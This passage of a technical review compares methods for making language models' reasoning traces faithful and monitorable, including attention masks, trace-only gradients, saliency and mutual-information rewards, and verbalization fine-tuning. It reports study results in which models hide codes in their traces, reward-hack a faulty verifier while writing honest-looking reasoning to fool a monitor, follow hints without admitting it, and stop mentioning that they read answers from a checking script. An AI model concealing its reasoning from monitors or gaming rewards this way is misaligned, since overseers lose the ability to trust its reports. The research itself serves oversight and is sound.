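| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.34 | 0.9 |

The traces get different advantages even if none of them would have led the model to answer correctly, so the model can learn from groups in which a pass-or-fail verifier would give every response a 0. The last column also shows a drawback, which is that the right-hand term acts most strongly on the trace that supports the correct answer least. If a trace restates 84 ÷ 12 × 5 and then wrongly arrives at 30, this term trains the model to answer 35 anyway, perhaps by redoing the sum from the restated expression. Dropping the term raised accuracy on the school mathematics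 problems of GSM8K from 57.1 to 62.2 per cent but lowered it from 98 to 81 per cent on long additions.

Removing the question matters more than the form of the reward. *RLP* (2025) describes a similar reward for pretraining, in which a model writes a short trace before the next word of a text and earns the resulting gain in log-probability. But the model still sees the preceding text when it predicts the word, so it can make the prediction without relying on the trace. *RLP* measures the gain against a prediction from the same text without a trace, so a trace that only repeats the text should earn little, whereas in Markovian training such a trace can earn a lot because it restores text the model can no longer see.

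### What the restriction costs

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the restriction. The unrestricted model had access to the question when it predicted the answer, in both training and testing.

| Task | Before training | Trace only | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
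| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The restriction lowered the average score across the five tasks by 3.6 percentage points. Most of that drop came from MMLU, where the 13-point gap is well beyond the sampling error. Losing access to the answer options can't fully explain the MMLU result, because ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice and shows no such gap.

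The gains over the untrained model look larger than they are. The untrained model scored 21.4 per cent on MMLU, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On ARC-Challenge, Wang and colleagues measured 86.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B before any faithfulness training, with worked examples in the prompt and ordinary access to the question. Viteri and colleagues' trained model, limited to a 50-token trace, reached 79.9 per cent on the same task. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be recovery of accuracy that the model had lost under the test conditions.

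On the additions, though, training changed the trace. Before training, Llama used its 150 tokens to explain how to add numbers, without adding any. Afterwards it wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and so on to the correct total. Training doesn't always produce such a procedure. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0 to 71.6 per cent on GSM8K but only from 0 to 0.5 per cent on the additions.

### Damaging the trace

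Viteri and colleagues damaged the traces of both versions and recorded how much accuracy each lost, to compare how much the answers depended on the trace. A positive number in the next table means the version restricted to its trace lost more accuracy. The average also includes two kinds of damage not shown, random characters and random digits.

| Task | Average gap (points) | Tokens deleted at random | Beginning removed | End removed |
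|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +25.0 | +42.4 | +43.9 | +6.9 |
| SVAMP | +11.2 | +20.4 | +4.6 | +7.6 |
| GSM8K | +5.3 | +6.9 | +4.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | +12.4 | −0.1 | +3.8 |
| Addition | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

There is no gap on the additions because both versions needed the trace there. Replacing 20 per cent of the characters roughly halved each version's correct answers. This fits the earlier evidence that vanilla RL makes a model use its trace when it can't do the task in one pass.

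On the other tasks the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the unrestricted model could still see the question when the researchers damaged its trace. A model that loses its only source of information will nearly always do worse than one that has a second source. The test therefore shows that the restriction works, but it doesn't show whether training changed how the model uses a trace. To find that out, researchers would have to let the restricted model see the question again and repeat the test.

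On ARC-Challenge, removing the beginning of the trace widened the gap far more than removing the end, whereas on GSM8K, where a calculation ends with its result, removing the end had the larger effect. One explanation is that the model names its chosen option at the start of an ARC trace and uses the rest to justify it. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen, because a model that must answer from the trace alone can simply write the answer there.

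Viteri and colleagues accept that their restriction ensures only that the trace is enough to produce the answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace that happens to support it. They consider this unlikely because the traces are short and the training penalises unusual ones, but they don't claim full faithfulness. In the abstract of *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, an earlier version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that a model able to predict the text that follows must have used its trace to understand the context.

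Even with this restriction, the model sees the question while it writes the trace. If the question includes the professor's guess of 35, the model can write 35 in the trace as its own result and then answer 35 from the trace. The reward will encourage this if such guesses are usually right. The experiments included no planted hints, so they don't show how often a model would acknowledge that its number came from the professor.

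### Could the trace contain a private code?

When the reasoning trace is the only path from the question to the answer, training can reward a model for hiding information in the trace, which researchers call steganography. For example, the model could begin a sentence with "so" when the answer is B and with "thus" when it is C.

Viteri and colleagues discourage such codes by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model's traces and those of the frozen model. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty's weight of 0.1 is enough to deter a long or conspicuous code but not a short one. Suppose the frozen model would write "so" and "thus" equally often. Using that choice as a signal adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the divergence. Two such choices can identify one of four options, and they add a penalty of 0.1 × 1.39 ≈ 0.14. Raising the correct option's probability from 0.25 to nearly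 1 increases the reward by 1.39 nats before standardisation, which is ten times the penalty.

Even if a code would be easy to use, training won't necessarily find it, since writing the answer in plain words works just as well and requires no shared code. The experimental evidence is consistent with this. Viteri and colleagues had other models predict the answers from Llama's GSM8K traces. Over three training runs, the rewards computed with Mistral 7B, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-2 rose along with Llama's own. GPT-2 is an old and much smaller model, so it is unlikely to be able to read a sophisticated code invented by Llama.

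So most of what Llama learned to write is probably ordinary language. But GPT-2 may have needed very little of that text to predict the answer. One printed trace, about the weights of two frogs, ends with the answer, that the larger frog weighs 108 pounds more. Even a weak model can copy that number without following the calculation, as Liu's small models did on the same dataset. The result also doesn't rule out a code alongside the plain text. A harder test would delete the final result from the trace and check whether Llama can still predict the answer much better than models from other families.

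### Masking the question while the model answers

Wang and colleagues keep the question in the model's input but prevent answer tokens from attending to it. Because a model may answer badly under a mask that it has never encountered, CASE first fine-tunes it on prepared examples. Here are the four kinds, adapted to the arithmetic example:

| Dataset | Question | Trace | Answer | Tokens trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
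| Standard | 84 ÷ 12 × 5 | 84 ÷ 12 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 | 35 | trace and answer |
| Counterfactual trace | 84 ÷ 12 × 5 | 84 ÷ 12 = 6, 6 × 5 = 30 | 30 | answer only |
| Biased question | the same, plus an MIT professor's belief that the answer is 40 | 84 ÷ 12 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 | 35 | answer only |
| Empty question | removed | 84 ÷ 12 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 | 35 | answer only |

The counterfactual examples teach the model to follow the trace even when the trace is wrong. In the biased examples, the trace ignores the professor, so the model learns to ignore him in its answer too. Training only on the answer tokens in these sets keeps the model from learning to write false reasoning, but it also keeps the biased examples from teaching the model to mention or resist a hint while writing the trace.

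After this fine-tuning, CASE applies the mask in every layer and attention head whenever the model writes an answer. Jia and colleagues use the same mask during the policy update, but CASE keeps it on when people use the model. In multiple-choice tasks, the mask leaves the answer options visible. In true-or-false tasks, it covers only 80 per cent of the question's tokens, because the model must be able to identify the statement it is judging.

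Wang and colleagues prove what the mask achieves. Once attention no longer brings the question to an answer position, the other parts of a layer can't bring it back in, because they process each position separately. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives

$$p(A \mid P, h_C) = p(A \mid h_C)$$

where *h_C* stands for the hidden states at the trace positions. Once those states are fixed, the question makes no further difference. But the proposition doesn't limit what the states contain, so the hidden-state route stays open. Two questions with the same trace text can still produce different hidden states and different answers.

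### How much of the gain is built into the measure?

Wang and colleagues combine their four tests, filler tokens (FT), early answering (EA), CIE and CDE, into one score:

$$\sqrt[4]{\text{FT} \times \text{EA} \times \text{CIE} \times (1 - \text{CDE})}$$

They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy with each half of the method separately:

| Version | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | CIE | CDE | Combined score |
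|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

Across the three models and four datasets in the study, the mask accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The combined score averaged 0.46 for the untrained models, 0.44 with fine-tuning only, 0.65 with the mask only and 0.69 with both. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score in 7 of the 12 cases, while the mask alone raised it in all 12.

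However, the mask was almost certain to raise the combined score. The filler-token test replaces the trace with dots, which leaves a masked model with neither its reasoning nor direct access to the question. It will therefore often give a different answer, regardless of how much it normally relies on the trace. The early-answering test has the same problem at its first cut, where the trace is empty. If the mask had changed only these two scores, the combined score on ARC-Easy would still have risen from 0.165 to 0.56. CDE, which records how often the answer changes with the question, also falls almost automatically when answer tokens can't attend to the question.

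The effect isn't completely automatic. A model guessing evenly among four options would change its answer 75 per cent of the time, but the masked models did so in only 61 to 64 per cent of cases. They could still see the options, and may have kept some answers because those looked more plausible than others. Information about the question may also have reached the answer through the dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that a simple classifier could read information about the correct answer from a large model's hidden states at filler positions, although this doesn't prove that the model used it.

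Lost information can't explain the scores on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, because guessing would change about half of the answers. Qwen3-8B changed 92.6 per cent of its answers before any training or masking, and 99.8 per cent with both. The dots may have led the model to produce something other than "true" or "false", which would count as a change.

CDE also changed unexpectedly on this dataset. Llama's CDE rose from 0.226 to 0.650 as the mask went from covering none of the question to covering all of it, although blocking the direct path should have lowered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that sees too little of the question has trouble keeping to the right decision. The hidden-state route, which CDE also covers, could have contributed.

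The fine-tuned model has an advantage on CIE because the counterfactual traces in its training data come from the same model and instructions as those in the test. A higher CIE therefore partly reflects training on similar traces.

Fine-tuning does improve accuracy under the mask. The mask alone lowered the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 72.8 to 66.6 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it to 74.8. There is less evidence that fine-tuning makes the faithfulness gains carry over to new tasks. After fine-tuning on StrategyQA, Llama scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy, slightly below its 0.627 with the mask alone. The other two models scored about 0.05 higher with this fine-tuning than with the mask alone.

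### Masking or deleting the question

Since CASE leaves the hidden-state route open, deleting the question seems stricter. Wang and colleagues tried this with their fine-tuned Llama, which wrote a trace with the question in view and then answered from the trace alone. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 93.8 per cent with deletion and 94.4 per cent with the mask, a difference of three questions out of 500. Taken at face value, this is good news for people who read traces, because the model lost almost no accuracy when it had only the words of its trace.

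The mask scored higher than deletion on the faithfulness tests, with a combined score of 0.646 against 0.374. But the scores for deletion are hard to believe. With the trace held fixed, changing a deleted question can't affect the answer, yet CDE was 0.202. Random sampling could produce some of those changes, but it can't explain why the model repeated its original answer 63 per cent of the time when the question was deleted and dots had replaced the trace. Apart from the filler-token score, the results resemble those of the fine-tuned model with the question fully visible, so the question may have remained in the input during some of the tests. Until someone resolves this, the comparison is not evidence that deletion makes a model less faithful.

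Wang and colleagues prefer the mask because it preserves the hidden states that the model computed while it could attend to the question. This may help the model, but a reader can't inspect those states.

### Does a restriction have to outlast training?

The CASE ablation gives some reason to worry about methods that act only during training. Fine-tuning taught Llama to follow whatever trace it was given, and its CDE fell from 0.358 to 0.230. But when the model could attend to the question normally, replacing the trace with dots left 92 per cent of its ARC-Easy answers unchanged. Models trained with the update mask might likewise return to the direct path from question to answer when the mask is removed.

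The ablation doesn't show that they do. CASE fine-tunes the model to imitate prepared examples, without a mask or a reward for answers reached through its own traces. ARC-Easy is also a poor test of dependence on a trace, because Llama can answer most of its questions without one. The large jump in the score comes from tests that the mask affects directly, so it is weak evidence of how strong a habit training could create.

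Jia and colleagues have more relevant evidence, since three of their four methods made lookup tables far more visible in the trace even though the models wrote their responses with ordinary attention. Restricting the update can therefore change behaviour in ways that persist without the restriction, although the models may still have used the prompt when they wrote the final version.

If the restriction stays in place after training, someone has to decide which parts of each prompt the answer may see, and a hint in a visible part can still influence the answer directly. Lifting the restriction after training avoids these problems, so it would be useful to know how much the answer still depends on the trace without it. Researchers could test a model trained with the update mask with the mask on and off, and a Markovian model with the question deleted and restored. They would need measures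 that don't depend on the mask itself, such as whether the model resists a wrong hint or mentions it.

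## Can changes to the reward do the same job?

Masks and restricted gradients don't check what a reader would learn from the trace, so a model can take every answer from its trace and still present a professor's guess as its own result. A reward can check this. Yu and colleagues rewarded traces for affecting the answer or for containing enough to reproduce it. Other researchers have rewarded traces for helping someone predict what the model will do or, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to disclose its shortcuts.

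### Rewarding the tokens that the answer needs

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, also mask attention, but they use the mask to find out which parts of a trace matter. In its simplest form, such a mask adds a number *m* to the attention score of each trace token *j* before the softmax:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + m_j$$

A value of 0 leaves the token unchanged, and a large negative value hides it. A value of −2 cuts its weight relative to an unmasked token to about 14 per cent of what it was. Because these values are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them until the mask identifies the tokens that the model needs to recover its answer. The importance of these tokens, called saliency, then becomes a reward alongside the usual reward for a correct answer.

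This reward can distinguish two responses that a verifier scores the same. If the model correctly works out 35 in its trace and answers 35, hiding the calculation should make that answer less likely. If the model arrives at 30 in its trace but copies 35 from the professor, hiding the trace should make little difference, so the response earns little saliency reward.

The revised version of AtManRL, whose abstract appears in OpenTrain AI's *AtManRL* (2026), combines the two rewards through "decoupled advantages". This usually means standardising each reward within the group before adding them, so that the larger reward doesn't drown out the smaller one. With equal weights, four invented responses would come out like this:

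| Correctness reward | Saliency reward | Advantage if the rewards are added first | Advantage if each is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | +1.18 | +2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −1.18 | −2 |

In the last column, a correct answer that didn't depend on its trace does no better than a wrong answer that did. The model can also learn from the saliency reward when all four answers are correct, as often happened late in the code-repair training.

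The first version of AtManRL tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and MMLU but did not test faithfulness. The revised version does, but many faithfulness measures depend strongly on trace length. For example, a mistake planted in a short trace is more likely to hit a step that matters, so a method could score better just by making traces shorter. The researchers therefore trained a series of models with length penalties of different strengths and compared AtManRL with the resulting trade-off curve.

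Across four benchmarks and three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, AtManRL was 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points above the curve for saliency, measured by how often a planted mistake changed the answer. It was 5.7 to 7.7 points above the curve for faithfulness, measured by how often the model acknowledged a planted hint. Its accuracy matched that of baselines with traces of similar length. These gains are modest, but controlling for trace length would also improve Jia and colleagues' experiments, since Grad-DE and Grad-Nec change with it.

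### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

A trace can affect the answer without explaining it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) therefore tests whether a trace helps a second language model, the simulator, predict the first model's behaviour. The first model answers a question with a hint and again without it. The simulator reads the hinted question and the first model's trace and answer, then predicts what that model answered without the hint. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful.

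A trace that presents the professor's guess as the result of a calculation would normally fail this test, because the simulator would predict the same answer without the professor. A trace that attributes the answer to the professor would normally fail too if the model would have given that answer anyway. The researchers discourage the model from misreporting whether it followed a hint, but not from following one.

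When a trace fails, the task model rewrites it to state the hint's influence. It has up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then raises the probability of faithful traces and lowers the probability of unfaithful ones. For hints, this is closer to imitation than to GRPO because the model writes only one trace per question. Pure reinforcement learning against the same simulator took more than 10 hours to reach the score that rewriting reached in two hours.

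On logical entailment questions, the simulator caught 87 per cent of hint-influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with fewer than 3 per cent false alarms. A second simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. Li and colleagues' experiment showed why this control is needed.

In one example, a woman ate her husband's last doughnut, and the user says they think this was acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its trace, then argued that taking the doughnut was a minor matter. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The model mentions this hint in both traces, but only the second shows that the hint changed its answer.

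The training carried over to kinds of hint the model had not seen, but not to evidence against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. On MMLU, the combined score for catches and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent for ordinary hints, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for evidence against an option. The method also did little for questions changed in more general ways, such as by asking about a different mineral. In the main experiment, the trace became slightly more useful to the simulator on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the simulator improved only because the answers became easier to predict.

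### Rewarding information without a judge

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose a reward that needs no simulator and no labels. It estimates how much the trace reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the prompt, which is the conditional mutual information *I(A; C | P)*. For response *i* in a group of *K*, the estimate is

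$$\hat{I}_i = \ln p(A_i \mid P, C_i) - \ln \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(A_i \mid P, C_k)$$

The training program takes the answer from one response and computes its probability after each of the other traces. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the estimate is ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If the professor's guess makes the answer 35 equally likely after every trace, the estimate is 0.

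An honest admission may therefore earn no reward. If the model states in every trace in a group that it will trust the professor, the traces all support the same answer, and swapping them makes no difference. Because the reward favours answers that vary with the reasoning, it encourages a form of necessity but not completeness, so a model could earn the full reward and still use the direct path.

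Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information between trace and answer is necessary for a trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. A trace that only contains an excerpt of the answer meets this condition. They acknowledge that their objective could lead a model to copy the whole answer into its trace, although they didn't observe this. Jia and colleagues' models came close to copying the whole answer when they drafted their lookup tables in the trace, even though they weren't rewarded for it.

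In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on hard mathematics problems with a faulty verifier that accepted any negative number. The model also earned a reward when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its trace. It learned to write honest-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer. The new reward made cheating and deception less common. Judging by the formula, this is probably because an honest-looking calculation does not make an unrelated negative number more likely.

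Anwar and colleagues compared this label-free reward with one that uses much more information, giving +1 when a monitor reading the trace reaches the same verdict as an oracle that judges the answer, and −1 otherwise. They report that the label-free reward can match this one at keeping traces monitorable. But estimating the label-free reward for a group of 16 takes 256 evaluations, because every answer is scored after every trace.

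### Teaching the model to admit shortcuts first

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) leave the reward unchanged and instead train the model before reinforcement learning, a step they call verbalization fine-tuning. They collect cases in which a hint changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but its trace didn't mention the hint. They then have Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning Llama produced without the hint so that it acknowledges following the hint, and train Llama to imitate the edited traces.

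They then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately bad reward. On 90 per cent of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was paid for giving it. Every version learned to follow the hints almost all the time. The results below are for hints that did not appear in the fine-tuning:

| Preparation | Acknowledged the hint before RL | Acknowledged the hint after RL | Undetected hint-following after RL |
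|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | about 12% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the rate of hint-following multiplied by the share of those responses that don't acknowledge the hint. Training the model to ignore hints worked well until the reward favoured following them. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to follow hints again, but it no longer tended to mention them.

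The rise from 43 to 94 per cent happened under a reward that did not depend on the trace. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model which already talks about hints discovers the rewarded shortcut while talking about it, so training reinforces both the shortcut and the talk. Yu and colleagues' worked solutions had a similar effect on reasoning. An update-time method might therefore perform very differently on a model prepared in this way.

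Hase and Potts found that their method improved the combined score by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning. But they did not combine their method with reinforcement learning for correct answers, the stage at which most of the improvement in Turpin and colleagues' experiment occurred. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach would work better before that reinforcement learning.

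Both methods start from examples built around known hints. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes Reward Description Training to avoid needing such examples. It compares high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt, infers what the reward seems to favour, and chooses the description that most improves the original model's reward when added to its prompt. The model then learns to state that description in its trace. Adding the description to the prompt was not enough, because nearly every trace then repeated it, whether the response scored high or low, so the update did not favour stating it.

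### What the alternatives require

| Method | What it needs beyond a verifier |
|---|---|
| The four update-time methods | A marked boundary between trace and answer, and changes to the update |
| AtManRL | Optimising an attention mask over the trace |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Paired questions, a simulator and rewritten traces |
| Mutual-information reward | Rescoring each answer after the other traces in its group |
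| Oracle reward | A monitor and correct labels for the behaviour |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Known hints, a judge and an editing model |

Jia and colleagues object that trace rewards typically need another model in the training loop. This objection applies to the simulator and the oracle, but not to AtManRL or the mutual-information reward. Verbalization fine-tuning needs other models only to prepare its data.

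The extra models, whether simulator or judge, can distinguish "the professor guessed 35" from an unexplained 35, which the update-time methods cannot do. They can also be wrong, and the trained model may learn to satisfy them instead of describing its reasoning. Jia and colleagues compare their methods with one another and with vanilla RL, but not with these alternatives. Ranking all the methods by their published scores would be misleading, because the models, hints and definitions of disclosure differ. A fair comparison could test all of them on the arithmetic task with a single, strict definition of disclosure.

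### When a penalty on the answer cleans up the trace

Rewarding or penalising a trace directly is risky. OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its trace can teach the model to hide bad behaviour from the monitor, and proposed applying such penalties only to outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) found that this precaution can fail, because penalising what a model says in its answer can remove the same content from its trace, an effect called feedback spillover.

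In one task, the researchers had Qwen3-8B submit an answer by running a Python script that checked it. They randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to open the script and read the answer there. They penalised the model for mentioning this in its output. The model kept reading the answer from the script, but it mentioned doing so less often in its reasoning trace, even though they had not penalised the trace.

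In an earlier version with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model at first wrote in its trace that the code gave the correct answer as 7. Later in training, it wrote as though it were solving the puzzle from scratch. Its success rate was 82.6 per cent with the penalty and 93.8 per cent without it. With four times as much training, success under the penalty rose to 87 per cent, while the judge's score for talk of the code in the traces fell to 0.05.

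The paper identifies two mechanisms. First, the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look innocent may start to make all its text look innocent. Second, the trace comes before the answer, so a trace that discusses the script makes an answer that mentions it more likely. Such answers lose reward, so training discourages the traces that led to them.

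The policy gradient shows the second mechanism directly. With *R*_task for the task reward and *R*_out for the penalty, which is zero or negative, a simple version of the update is

$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{out}})\,\big[\nabla \ln p(C \mid P) + \nabla \ln p(A \mid P, C)\big]$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. **Reward targeting** drops *R*_out ∇ ln *p(C | P)*, the term through which the penalty on the answer changes the probability of the trace. Suppose two responses both solve the task, but only one discusses the script in its trace, and it loses a point for also mentioning the script in its answer. Ordinary training gives that trace a reward of 0 and the other trace a reward of 1. With reward targeting, both traces receive 1, and the penalty acts only on the answer.

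With reward targeting, the same weights still produce both the trace and the output. **Mind and Face** uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output. In the terminal experiments, training took about 30 per cent longer with this method. Generating text should take at most twice the compute, since in the worst case both models process every token.

The researchers tested both remedies in three settings and averaged their results over ten runs:

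| Task | Effect of the output penalty on the trace | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an answer from a script | Fewer mentions of the script | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
| Answering with the help of a hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions survived, but the reward fell almost to zero |

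The polynomial result is not a case of concealment, because the model was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative, a step it can skip by factoring with the product rule. Its reasoning may have changed to match what it wrote. The hint task is more worrying, because the model had to use the hint to earn its reward. Each remedy used alone also preserved mentions of the hint in that task, but somewhat reduced the reward. The paper's claim that monitorability improves with no loss of performance therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

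### Could the CoT-only gradient make spillover worse?

Jia and colleagues reward only correct answers or passed tests, so their experiments contain no output penalty that could spill over. Developers who also penalise what a model says in its answers would face a conflict between the two lines of work. The argument for this conflict comes from the formulas, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The CoT-only gradient discards the weight updates from answer positions, so the model can learn what to omit from the answer only through the trace. It might learn to omit the same content from the trace, or to store a signal in the hidden states that keeps that content out of the answer.

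The other update-time methods could also strengthen the second mechanism if they make answers follow the trace. Suppose that under vanilla RL, an answer mentions the script 60 per cent of the time after a trace that discusses it and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If each mention in an answer is penalised by one point, discussing the script in the trace lowers the average reward by 0.3 points. If closer dependence on the trace changes the rates to 95 and 5 per cent, the reduction is 0.9 points, and the pressure to keep the script out of the trace is three times as strong.

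Mind and Face would not combine easily with the CoT-only gradient. A separate Face writes only the answer, so a gradient restricted to trace positions would leave it untrained. Reward targeting is a better fit. The program could apply the verifier's reward through the CoT-only gradient and the output penalty through an ordinary gradient at answer positions, with the keys and values from the trace held constant. The penalty could still affect the trace through the shared weights. To measure how much, the program could run the script task with an output penalty under vanilla RL, under the CoT-only gradient and under this combination.
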